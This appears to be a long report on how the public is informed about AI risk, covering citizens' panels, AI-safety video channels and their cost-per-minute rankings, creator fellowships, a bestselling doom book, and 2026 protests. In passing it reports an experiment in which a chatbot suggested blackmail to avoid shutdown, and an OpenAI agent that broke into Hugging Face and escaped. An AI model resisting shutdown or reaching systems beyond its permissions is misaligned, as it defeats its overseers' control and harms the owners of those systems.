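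OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. Respondents mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. This is a clearer result than most panels have had, though OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

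Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft have also sought public input together. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

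In the reactions Stanford published, Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, and a Meta vice-president praised the collaboration. Neither named anything their company would change. Stanford planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

### What participants learned

The Stanford forum was a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so the method is good at measuring how their opinions change.

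The best published figures on learning about AI come from a poll that Meta sponsored in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in four countries who spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys before and after the weekend but did not take part in the discussions. The table gives the percentage of participants who answered each knowledge question correctly in each survey.

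| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can people use chatbots? | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| What are some challenges of using them? | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How do they work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What are hallucinations? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data do language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

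Participants learned mainly that chatbots "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. Although the briefing materials contained the answer to every question, only 37% of American participants could identify an accurate description of how a chatbot works after the weekend. People can have a sensible opinion about whether a chatbot should tell users it is a machine without knowing how it works. The argument about loss of control is harder to assess without that knowledge, because it starts from how developers train a model.

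Some of the gain may have come from the survey itself, as people who could not define a hallucination the first time might have looked it up. The comparison group could help to rule this out, but the published table of scores covers participants only. Even with those scores, the comparison would be imperfect. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener. They were also better educated than the public in at least the United States, where 68% of them had some higher education. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this and describe them as generalisable to each country's population, which is too confident for people recruited from an opt-in online panel.

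The weekend made people slightly more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% among American participants and from 66% to 75% among Spanish participants. Swiss participants also became more favourable. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll in Norway, with a control group, on whether public bodies should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses.

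These results fit GovAI's finding that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, and they cast doubt on the assumption that an informed public will be alarmed. However, all three events dealt mainly with everyday uses of AI, and a technology company or a technical university organised two of them. None shows how people would react to several days of discussion about losing control of AI.

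### Can lay people handle technical questions?

In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a 5% limit. A specialist would object to any single figure, since a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that sorts emails but disastrous in one that assists emergency operators. The panel's proposed oversight board would address this objection if it worked as one participant described, classifying each system by its risk and then deciding how to audit it.

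Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the panel, told Mehr Demokratie that participants asked more searching questions than he usually hears from government technology staff. Panel members wanted to know what happens to their data when another company buys a supplier, and whether they would ever find out that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them. The comparison is one guest's impression, and it comes from an article that Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for more direct democracy, wrote with AI's help.

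The Swiss panel was less successful when it tried to design a technical solution. It wanted a label to prove that a person had made a work, perhaps with an encrypted digital signature. A signature can show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the signer got the text from a chatbot. The aim was reasonable, and an engineer could have quickly pointed out the flaw.

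Lay participants therefore seem able to decide what they want from AI and to spot gaps in accountability, but they need experts available while they draft as well as during the briefing. Snohomish's panel lacked some of the most useful experts because the county executive kept its staff away to protect the panel's independence. As a result, participants could not question the people who would have to carry out their recommendations. Several participants complained, and a councillor who had backed the panel agreed.

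### Who sets the question

The sponsor usually decides what a panel discusses. Meta chose the four countries and asked how chatbots should behave, but did not ask whether it should build more powerful systems. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, a participant, found the facilitators "very dismissive" of concerns about data centres' effect on the environment. The facilitators replied that they had limited time and had to concentrate on what the county controls.

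Organisers have partial remedies. Outside groups checked the briefing materials for Stanford's forum on agents, which helps keep the information balanced but does not widen the question put to participants. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the final report as an appendix. The Swiss organisers went furthest by letting participants choose their own issues.

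Critics also complain that sponsors can ignore the results. But binding powers would be hard to justify, because nobody elected the 29 people in Snohomish and voters cannot remove them. A promise to respond in public, like the one the county council made, is a reasonable compromise. It is easier to keep when the panel's question matches a decision the sponsor has to make anyway. Stanford tried to choose such a question in October 2025, when it held a deliberative poll on the contents of Colorado's AI law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 254 participants and 340 people in control groups.

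Panels reach very few people, and even DemocracyNext concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand. Their supporters answer that a panel is a sample, so it can represent a county without educating it. That is a fair defence of panels as a way to make policy, but they still do almost nothing to spread knowledge about AI beyond their members.

### Loss of control on the agenda

Few panels have discussed the risks that most concern specialists. Before the Swiss panel met, 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a slightly larger share than for job losses. The participants could have made this risk one of their five issues but did not. In their preamble, they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions by itself, but they do not propose how to set such limits.

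The briefing may explain part of this, since EPFL's list of its speakers' topics includes energy, open models and digital sovereignty, but not loss of control. Participants may also have preferred problems that the Swiss government could act on. A county or a small country has little influence over how American and Chinese companies train their most advanced models, so a sponsor can defend leaving out loss of control.

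*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly on this subject. They compare the race between AI developers to a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each company and country would prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but only if it trusts the others to slow down too. That trust requires independent inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who are invited by the companies and apply the companies' own standards would not reassure a rival government. A panel drawn from the whole world and independent of companies and governments might be more credible.

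The campaign Citizens' Track on AI also wants citizens' deliberation to be central to international talks. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the United Nations' next dialogue on AI governance.

A global panel on the pace of AI would be much harder to brief than one on a county's software. Snohomish's participants could read a list of the tools their government used, but nobody can list the ways AI might escape control, and experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. Inviting one believer and one sceptic would imply that expert opinion is evenly split. To match the real balance of opinion, organisers would first have to decide who counts as an expert. They would also need funding, and would have to persuade the Chinese government to let them invite its citizens by lottery.

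## Online video about AI risk

The Snohomish panel gave 29 people about 40 hours with AI. Online video reaches many more people, but for much less time. The most popular video from the careers service 80,000 Hours has had millions of views, and the average view lasted less than ten minutes.

Robert Miles has been explaining alignment on YouTube for about ten years, and for most of that time almost nobody else did. The field's donors spent the past decade trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments, and only recently turned to creators with mass audiences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). 80,000 Hours relied on newsletters, articles and very long podcasts until it started a YouTube channel in 2025. Messinger and Floyd explained in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that "today's world calls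 for video".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began paying creators in the same year. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* favours people who would make AI a regular subject and who already have a following, which a campaign group would struggle to build. ControlAI's own videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million.

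### Minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which channels achieve the most for their money. Both had a practical interest in the answer. Marcus Abramovitch helps to distribute grants through Manifund, a funding platform, and Austin Chen's introduction to the study mentions that Manifund might run a fellowship for video creators. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

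adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ cost

*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, viewers watched 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes in total. If the film's cost is taken to be the $20,000 prize it won, it got about 228 minutes of viewing per dollar, before adjusting for quality. If Shepherd's time and expenses came to $40,000, the figure would be 114. Abramovitch estimates that YouTube advertising gets about eight minutes per dollar.

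The three quality weights are matters of judgement. Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen person and rises with the viewers' influence, so an audience of just the American president might score a billion. The audience weights ran from 2 for TikTok viewers to 12 for Miles's viewers. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch found most of the 50 at a social event and at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco popular with people interested in AI safety. Their answers are therefore decent evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but little evidence of how well he reaches strangers.

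Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, on a scale where Miles's average video scores 1. A rater who values two minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles's would give that video 0.5, and no other channel scored above 0.5. Alignment measures how closely the message matches the one the rater wants to spread, from −1 to 1. Abramovitch chose these weights after watching many of the videos and invited readers to substitute their own. None of the weights directly measures whether a video is accurate.

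### A ranking that moves easily

AI Species, a channel run by Drew Spartz, and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution ranked near the top in adjusted minutes per dollar, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Most long podcasts and short clips did worse. A good channel produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Cognitive Revolution scored high partly because the study subtracted income from costs. The podcast cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so the study divided by $250,000. Dividing by the full cost would cut its score by two-thirds.

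Michael Dickens, a reader of the study, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The table compares his figures with the ranking by unadjusted minutes per dollar, which can be derived from other scores he published.

| Channel | Place by minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 1 | 36 |
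| AI Species | 2 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 3 | 23 |
| FLI podcast | 4 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 5 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 6 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 8 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 9 or 10 | 1 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 9 or 10 | 217 |

Trazzi's clips rank last by minutes watched per dollar but first by views per dollar, because they are short and cheap. Rational Animations ranks eighth by minutes per dollar and ninth by views per dollar, since it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

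The quality weights can change the order just as much. The study credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar. His overall weight of 12 raises that to 379, well above the range for a good channel. If his audience justified a weight of only 6, he would score 190 and rank below any channel scoring between 190 and 379.

Trazzi's corrected figures gave his TikTok clips 160 minutes per dollar, which his first set of weights raised to about 324. During the discussion, another reader doubted that anything on TikTok deserved a fidelity weight of 0.9, arguing that most people there are idly scrolling. Trazzi halved the weight to 0.45, which lowered the score to 162. With Abramovitch's overall weight of about 0.1, the clips would score 16.

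The underlying data were also questionable. Trazzi pointed out that the study had credited the FLI podcast with the 17 million views of FLI's whole YouTube channel. The podcast itself had about one million, which would lower its views per dollar from 35 to two. Miles replied that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million, and that the study had left out his popular AI videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.

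Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid time. Abramovitch defended the same approach to Trazzi's costs, arguing that creators could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves. The rule is sensible, but it makes the result depend on a guess about what a creator's time is worth. The host of Doom Debates complained that the method penalises young channels, which spend money now to win viewers later. Abramovitch preferred to measure what had already happened, since every creator would predict growth.

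With errors this large, the ranking is a poor guide to which of two good channels should get a grant. It is better evidence that successful videos get people's attention much more cheaply than advertising, because the difference in cost is so large. But most of the channels on the list had already been running for a while. A donor who funds ten beginners also pays for those who give up after six videos, and the study did not count the ones who gave up.

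### AI in Context

80,000 Hours' channel, AI in Context, has published the fullest accounts of online video about AI risk. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) covers two documentaries presented by Aric Floyd. One dramatises *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI progress leads quickly to superintelligence. The other explains how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler".

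| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
|---|---|---|
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

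The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second cost slightly more and got less than a third as many views as the first, even though people watched more of it. Messinger suggests that the first did better because it had a more emotional ending and people shared it more. Links from outside YouTube supplied 4% of the first video's traffic, compared with 1.1% of the second's. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but two videos are too few to test them.

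The cost per hour of viewing is very low, but the value of that hour is much less certain. Messinger puts it between a third and a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading 80,000 Hours' website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of people the organisation wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But most of them would not have found 80,000 Hours any other way.

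Across that range, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. Messinger says that even at the lowest valuation, the videos compare well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile, but does not give those programmes' costs. The range is a hundredfold because the team has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards. The team had not yet settled on a final measure of success.

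### Exposure, learning and action

Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, objected that Abramovitch and Chen had treated exposure as a measure of effectiveness. YouTube was built for advertisers, and its data show creators when viewers stopped watching but not whether they understood anything. A viewer who leaves a video on while cooking adds as much watch time as one who takes notes.

Percy recommends videos that stop to ask viewers questions. During his own workshops, the share of people who thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. Percy disclosed that he was recommending his own kind of work. His figures measure a change of attitude within one session, without a comparison group, so they don't show that people learned anything. But a video could just as easily test understanding by asking why an AI system might resist being switched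 off.

Counting minutes watched also gives misleading videos the same credit as informative ones. One viewer complained that the *AI 2027* documentary had not made clear how much the forecast depended on its authors' judgements. Spartz told creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but creators paid by the minute have a strong incentive to choose the most frightening detail available.

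Paid promotion can also raise view counts. Trazzi suspected that some podcasts in the study had bought many of their views, because they had far fewer likes than expected. He considered 50 likes on 20,000 views, a rate of 0.25%, at least 20 times too low for an audience that had found the video on its own. Abramovitch replied that money spent on promotion already counts as a cost. That does not account for viewers' attention, and Chen agreed that people who arrive through an advertisement are usually less engaged. The audience weight could allow for this, but only if creators disclosed how many views they had bought.

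The argument about short videos was harder to settle. Abramovitch said the real aim was to get people to change careers, protest or write to their governments, and doubted that a clip of under a minute had ever done that. Spartz agreed that short clips rarely move people to act, citing the fact that sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones. Trazzi replied that clips introduce people to the subject, and that these people then see more about it. One of his clips had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 views led someone to follow his account.

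How directly a video asks for action may matter more than its length. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* reports that FLI has funded Siliconversations, an animated channel. The channel's video about emailing politicians led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40. Staff involved told Trazzi that a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who click on a video about emailing politicians may already be willing to do it. It still shows that a count of minutes can be a poor predictor of action, since the formula would almost certainly have favoured the Rational Animations video.

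Abramovitch accepted that minutes are an imperfect proxy and lose some value as a video gets longer. Under the formula, 100 million people watching for two minutes are worth as much as 3.3 million watching for an hour. Abramovitch would confidently choose the longer video only if it had five or six million viewers.

### Fellowships for creators

Mox soon used the study's figures to propose a three-month fellowship to train 20 creators, arguing that a dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 minutes of attention. That average came largely from established channels, so it was an optimistic forecast for beginners.

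Chen also started a smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, with Akshyae Singh. Its first call for applicants offered flights, housing, a stipend and mentors such as Miles for eight weeks in San Francisco. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade, warned fellows at the closing event in Berkeley that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to most people.

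Singh's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) reports that Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. Between January and March they made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, went from an average of 20,000 views per video to 200,000. About 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from organisations such as FLI, ControlAI, BlueDot and Seismic.

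These are good results for eight weeks, but Singh does not give the programme's cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 120 minutes per dollar that Mox had promised. The later contracts show that AI safety groups liked the fellows' work, but they are weaker evidence that the public learned from it. Some fellows, including Trazzi, whose clips had caused so much argument, already had audiences when they arrived. Singh concluded from the first round that Frame should concentrate on inputs, such as making more videos and testing more ideas, because outcomes would follow. Frame would still need to check whether they did.

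Frame's second group had 14 fellows and ran from 7 September to 15 November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* (2026) lists a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and a professor who teaches AI ethics among them. Several fellows were to work with a safety organisation, such as MATS or the Center for AI Safety. Frame has begun to recruit experienced professionals to explain AI safety, but it has not yet published results for this group.

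A rival programme let creators make videos about anything, because its organisers wanted them to build loyal audiences of their own and raise AI only if they cared about it. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes how nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley for a month in July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. Creators had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave.

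Most of the creators did not have a viral hit, and some of the hits had nothing to do with AI. The most successful AI video that Transformer mentions, with more than six million views, debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use. A fashion creator with 1.3 million followers posted about the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, which was what the organisers had hoped for. One organiser wanted the programme to deliver more views per dollar than advertising, but the organisers had not yet completed an evaluation. A total view count would include videos unrelated to AI, such as one of a man trying to make salt from his tears.

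The organisers said they would welcome videos that argued against worrying about extinction, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and saw none that did. The creators may have found the arguments for worrying convincing, but they were also living with people who believed those arguments and paid for the house. When the reporter asked whether the programme was manufacturing a grassroots movement, several creators shrugged, and one replied that it did fit "the technical definition".

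### Who is watching

Creators know little about whether their viewers are new to AI safety. 80,000 Hours sent the *AI 2027* documentary to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, many of whom presumably knew the subject. Even if all of them had watched it, they would account for only a small part of its 8.9 million views. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose after the first wave of viewers, so its appeal extended well beyond the mailing list. Many later viewers were probably new to 80,000 Hours, but they may have seen other videos about AI risk.

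The same people may also be watching several channels. Trazzi's impression is that regular viewers of AI safety videos subscribe to most of the channels. A Manifund page from around January 2026 listed 324,000 subscribers for AI in Context, 257,000 for AI Species, 168,000 for Miles and 99,000 for Siliconversations. These add up to 848,000 subscriptions, but the number of people could be much lower. YouTube shows creators how many views come from existing subscribers, and Dickens suggested giving those views less weight, which the study did not do.

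Creators from outside the field offer a better chance of reaching newcomers. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who makes TikTok videos mainly about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience were women and that her viewers included people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She thought her viewers might not otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety. Self-selection is reduced because people who follow Oganah for career advice have not chosen to watch a video about AI risk, though they may not finish one if they see it.

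There is even less information about viewers' jobs. Trazzi reports that 88% of his TikTok audience is over 25, and that advertisers pay almost $15 per thousand views on his YouTube channel, a high rate that suggests viewers with money to spend. Both figures are consistent with an audience of professionals, but neither shows what viewers do for a living. Singh gives more specific examples. A policy course at the University of California, Berkeley, requires students to use Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill, and three universities contacted another fellow, Veronica Hylak, after her videos on psychosis linked to chatbots. A class of future policy advisers would add very few views to a video, but their teacher could find out what they had understood.

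## Books, films and protests aimed at the general public

From 2000 until about 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped pay for the creators' month in Berkeley, worked mainly on how to build superhuman AI safely. It then turned to warning the public about the race to build such AI, as MIRI (2025) explained in an appeal for donations.

By then its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had lost hope in the research. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", on 1 April 2022. It was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. A year later he predicted in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore,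 read the article. He told Transformer that he had known nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier, and he now runs the AI Risk Network, one of the channels in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking.

Political setbacks gave other campaigners a reason to appeal to the public as well as to officials. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, work behind the scenes led to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Campaigners hoped public support would make such gains harder to reverse.

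### A bestseller about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and knowledge, everyone will die, and they stress that they mean this literally.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. These ranks are relative to other books on sale that week, so they can't be converted into a number of copies sold. At one point the book had about 5,000 pre-orders. One LessWrong reader noted that it had few Amazon reviews and asked what its place on the list meant. Another replied that bookshops take the list seriously when deciding what to stock.

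Far more people probably encountered the authors than read the book. According to MIRI, they appeared on CNN, CBS, NPR and the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, and millions of people viewed their interviews. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, though MIRI had never expected a profit. MIRI wanted donors to fund more work of this kind and set a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the matching funds.

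MIRI's evidence that the book changed anything comes mainly from conversations. Its staff found that strangers and friends were more aware of the danger and that meetings with policymakers went better than a year earlier, and several members of Congress told them the book had influenced their thinking. In an anniversary post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) add that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January. But people who meet MIRI's staff are not typical of the public, and AI was constantly in the news that year. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

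On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, called the book a "slam dunk" but offered no measurement. Sabien said MIRI wants to try unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but MIRI would still need to find out which ones had worked. It planned to hire someone in 2026 to assess which arguments and kinds of communication were effective.

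The authors' giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies for the anniversary was a cheap opportunity to do this. If more people asked than there were copies, the authors could have chosen recipients at random and, three months later, surveyed everyone who had asked.

### What reviewers objected to

Reviews were polarised. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Yudkowsky first described the danger when researchers expected to write an AI's reasoning by hand. Developers now train neural networks instead, but Collier complained that the authors' conclusions were exactly the same. Modern systems also learn from human writing, which might give them something like human values.

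Sabien replied that the argument had never depended on how people build AI. On this view, any system capable enough to end wars or greatly extend life would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody fully understood it. Another commenter objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "will kill everyone", since an unsafe AI might make a deal with people, or have no goals of its own and remain a tool. Sabien answered that the two claims do not conflict, which is true, but a reader who accepts the weaker claim still needs a further argument to accept the title's claim.

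The book's certainty sets it apart from most writing about AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalled asking MIRI why a donor should fund it instead of groups with better credentials or more famous supporters. MIRI answered, "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the uncertain majority of people in AI safety. Certainty makes the title memorable but can put off people outside the field. The environmental writer Jeremy Williams, for example, had not planned to read the book and called its title hyperbolic (Williams (2026), in *Book review*).

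Other communicators have left more room for doubt. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* presents a video about the book and a reading list that includes critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote *Obsolete* for people who suspect that AI is mostly hype. It discusses whether AI is a bubble or humanity's last invention, and treats the choice between present harms and existential threats as a false one.

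### A statement and a documentary

Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama.

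The 2023 statement on extinction proposed no specific policy. The company heads who signed it did not sign the newer statement, which would stop their companies from building superintelligence. The newer statement's signatures are therefore better evidence of support for a specific policy. Bannon and Rice, who agree on little else, both signed it, which suggests that support is not limited to one party. But famous signatories mainly help to attract attention, and few of those outside AI research have any special knowledge of whether superintelligence is dangerous.

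The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. In it, Roher, who was about to become a father, questions both people who fear AI and people who welcome it. Cinema audiences are more likely than online viewers to watch to the end. But going to the cinema takes money and an evening, so a documentary about AI probably attracts people who are already curious about the subject, and ticket sales alone can't show how many viewers were new to it.

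### How many people came to the protests

Protests against advanced AI were small until late 2026. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI's American branch, said in 2024 that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, a video creator, found a short PauseAI protest frustrating because a company could easily ignore it. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and a few other activists held hunger strikes in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India.

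Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race, which held a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 to demand that company heads commit to a pause if every other company did the same. Soares and Elmore spoke. Transformer's reporter described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white, and joked that it would have fitted into a couple of train carriages.

The table shows turnout at the main 2026 protests with available figures. The later numbers come from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

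| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI march in London | About 300 |
| March | Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic in San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, outside a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable's walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
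| 1 November | PauseAI rally in Berlin | About 90 |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug march in London | Hundreds |

PauseAI's largest turnout more than tripled between February and November. The news helped, though its organisers may also have become better at organising. OpenAI's escaped agent made headlines in July. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

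Even a thousand people is a small protest for a national cause, and the Berlin rally drew ninety. It took place a day before a government summit on digital policy and called on Germany to start negotiations for an international AI agreement. PauseAI publicised an appeal for such an agreement, backed by 153 professors, in its press release. Although a rally of that size cannot show a minister that voters care, it can give a journalist a reason to mention the appeal.

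### What the data-centre protests show

Local opposition to data centres is much larger than the protests over AI safety. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were campaigning against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Some towns had to hold public meetings outdoors to fit the crowds. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a proposed data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched with PauseAI in London in February, and the project collapsed.

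This comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. Many Americans have used ControlAI's online tool to write to their representatives, so people will also act on superintelligence when doing so is easy. The petitioners could also appeal to a local council with the power to refuse a building permit, whereas no office in London can stop companies around the world from developing more powerful AI.

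The petitioners were opposing data centres, not asking for AI safety. People who oppose data centres usually talk about water, electricity bills, noise and the landscape. They get what they want if the developer builds in another county, which makes AI no safer. A petitioner may use ChatGPT every day and never have heard of alignment. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, but it does not show what they think about losing control of AI.

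The comparison shows that people will organise about AI when the harm is local, someone nearby can prevent it, and they have a realistic chance of winning. Campaigners for AI safety cannot count the 800 groups as supporters, but they could look for demands with the same features, such as a state law requiring independent tests of AI in local hospitals.

### Allies and entry points

Safety campaigners have found allies with very different politics. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, won praise from the actor Whoopi Goldberg and from Bannon. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called it "clearly written and compelling" on the book's website. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The following month, he warned of extinction when he proposed the data-centre ban. The meeting may have influenced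 him, though he was probably already interested in the issue when he visited.

Such alliances can also have drawbacks, as the ban shows. Transformer objects that the bill never defines the "safe and effective" AI it demands and has no plan for reaching an international treaty. Developers could respond by building in countries with weaker rules, though the bill tries to limit this through export controls. Some of Sanders's circle also distrust AI safety groups. His adviser Faiz Shakir accused them of "coziness around AI development". On the right, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) dismissed the September protests as manufactured.

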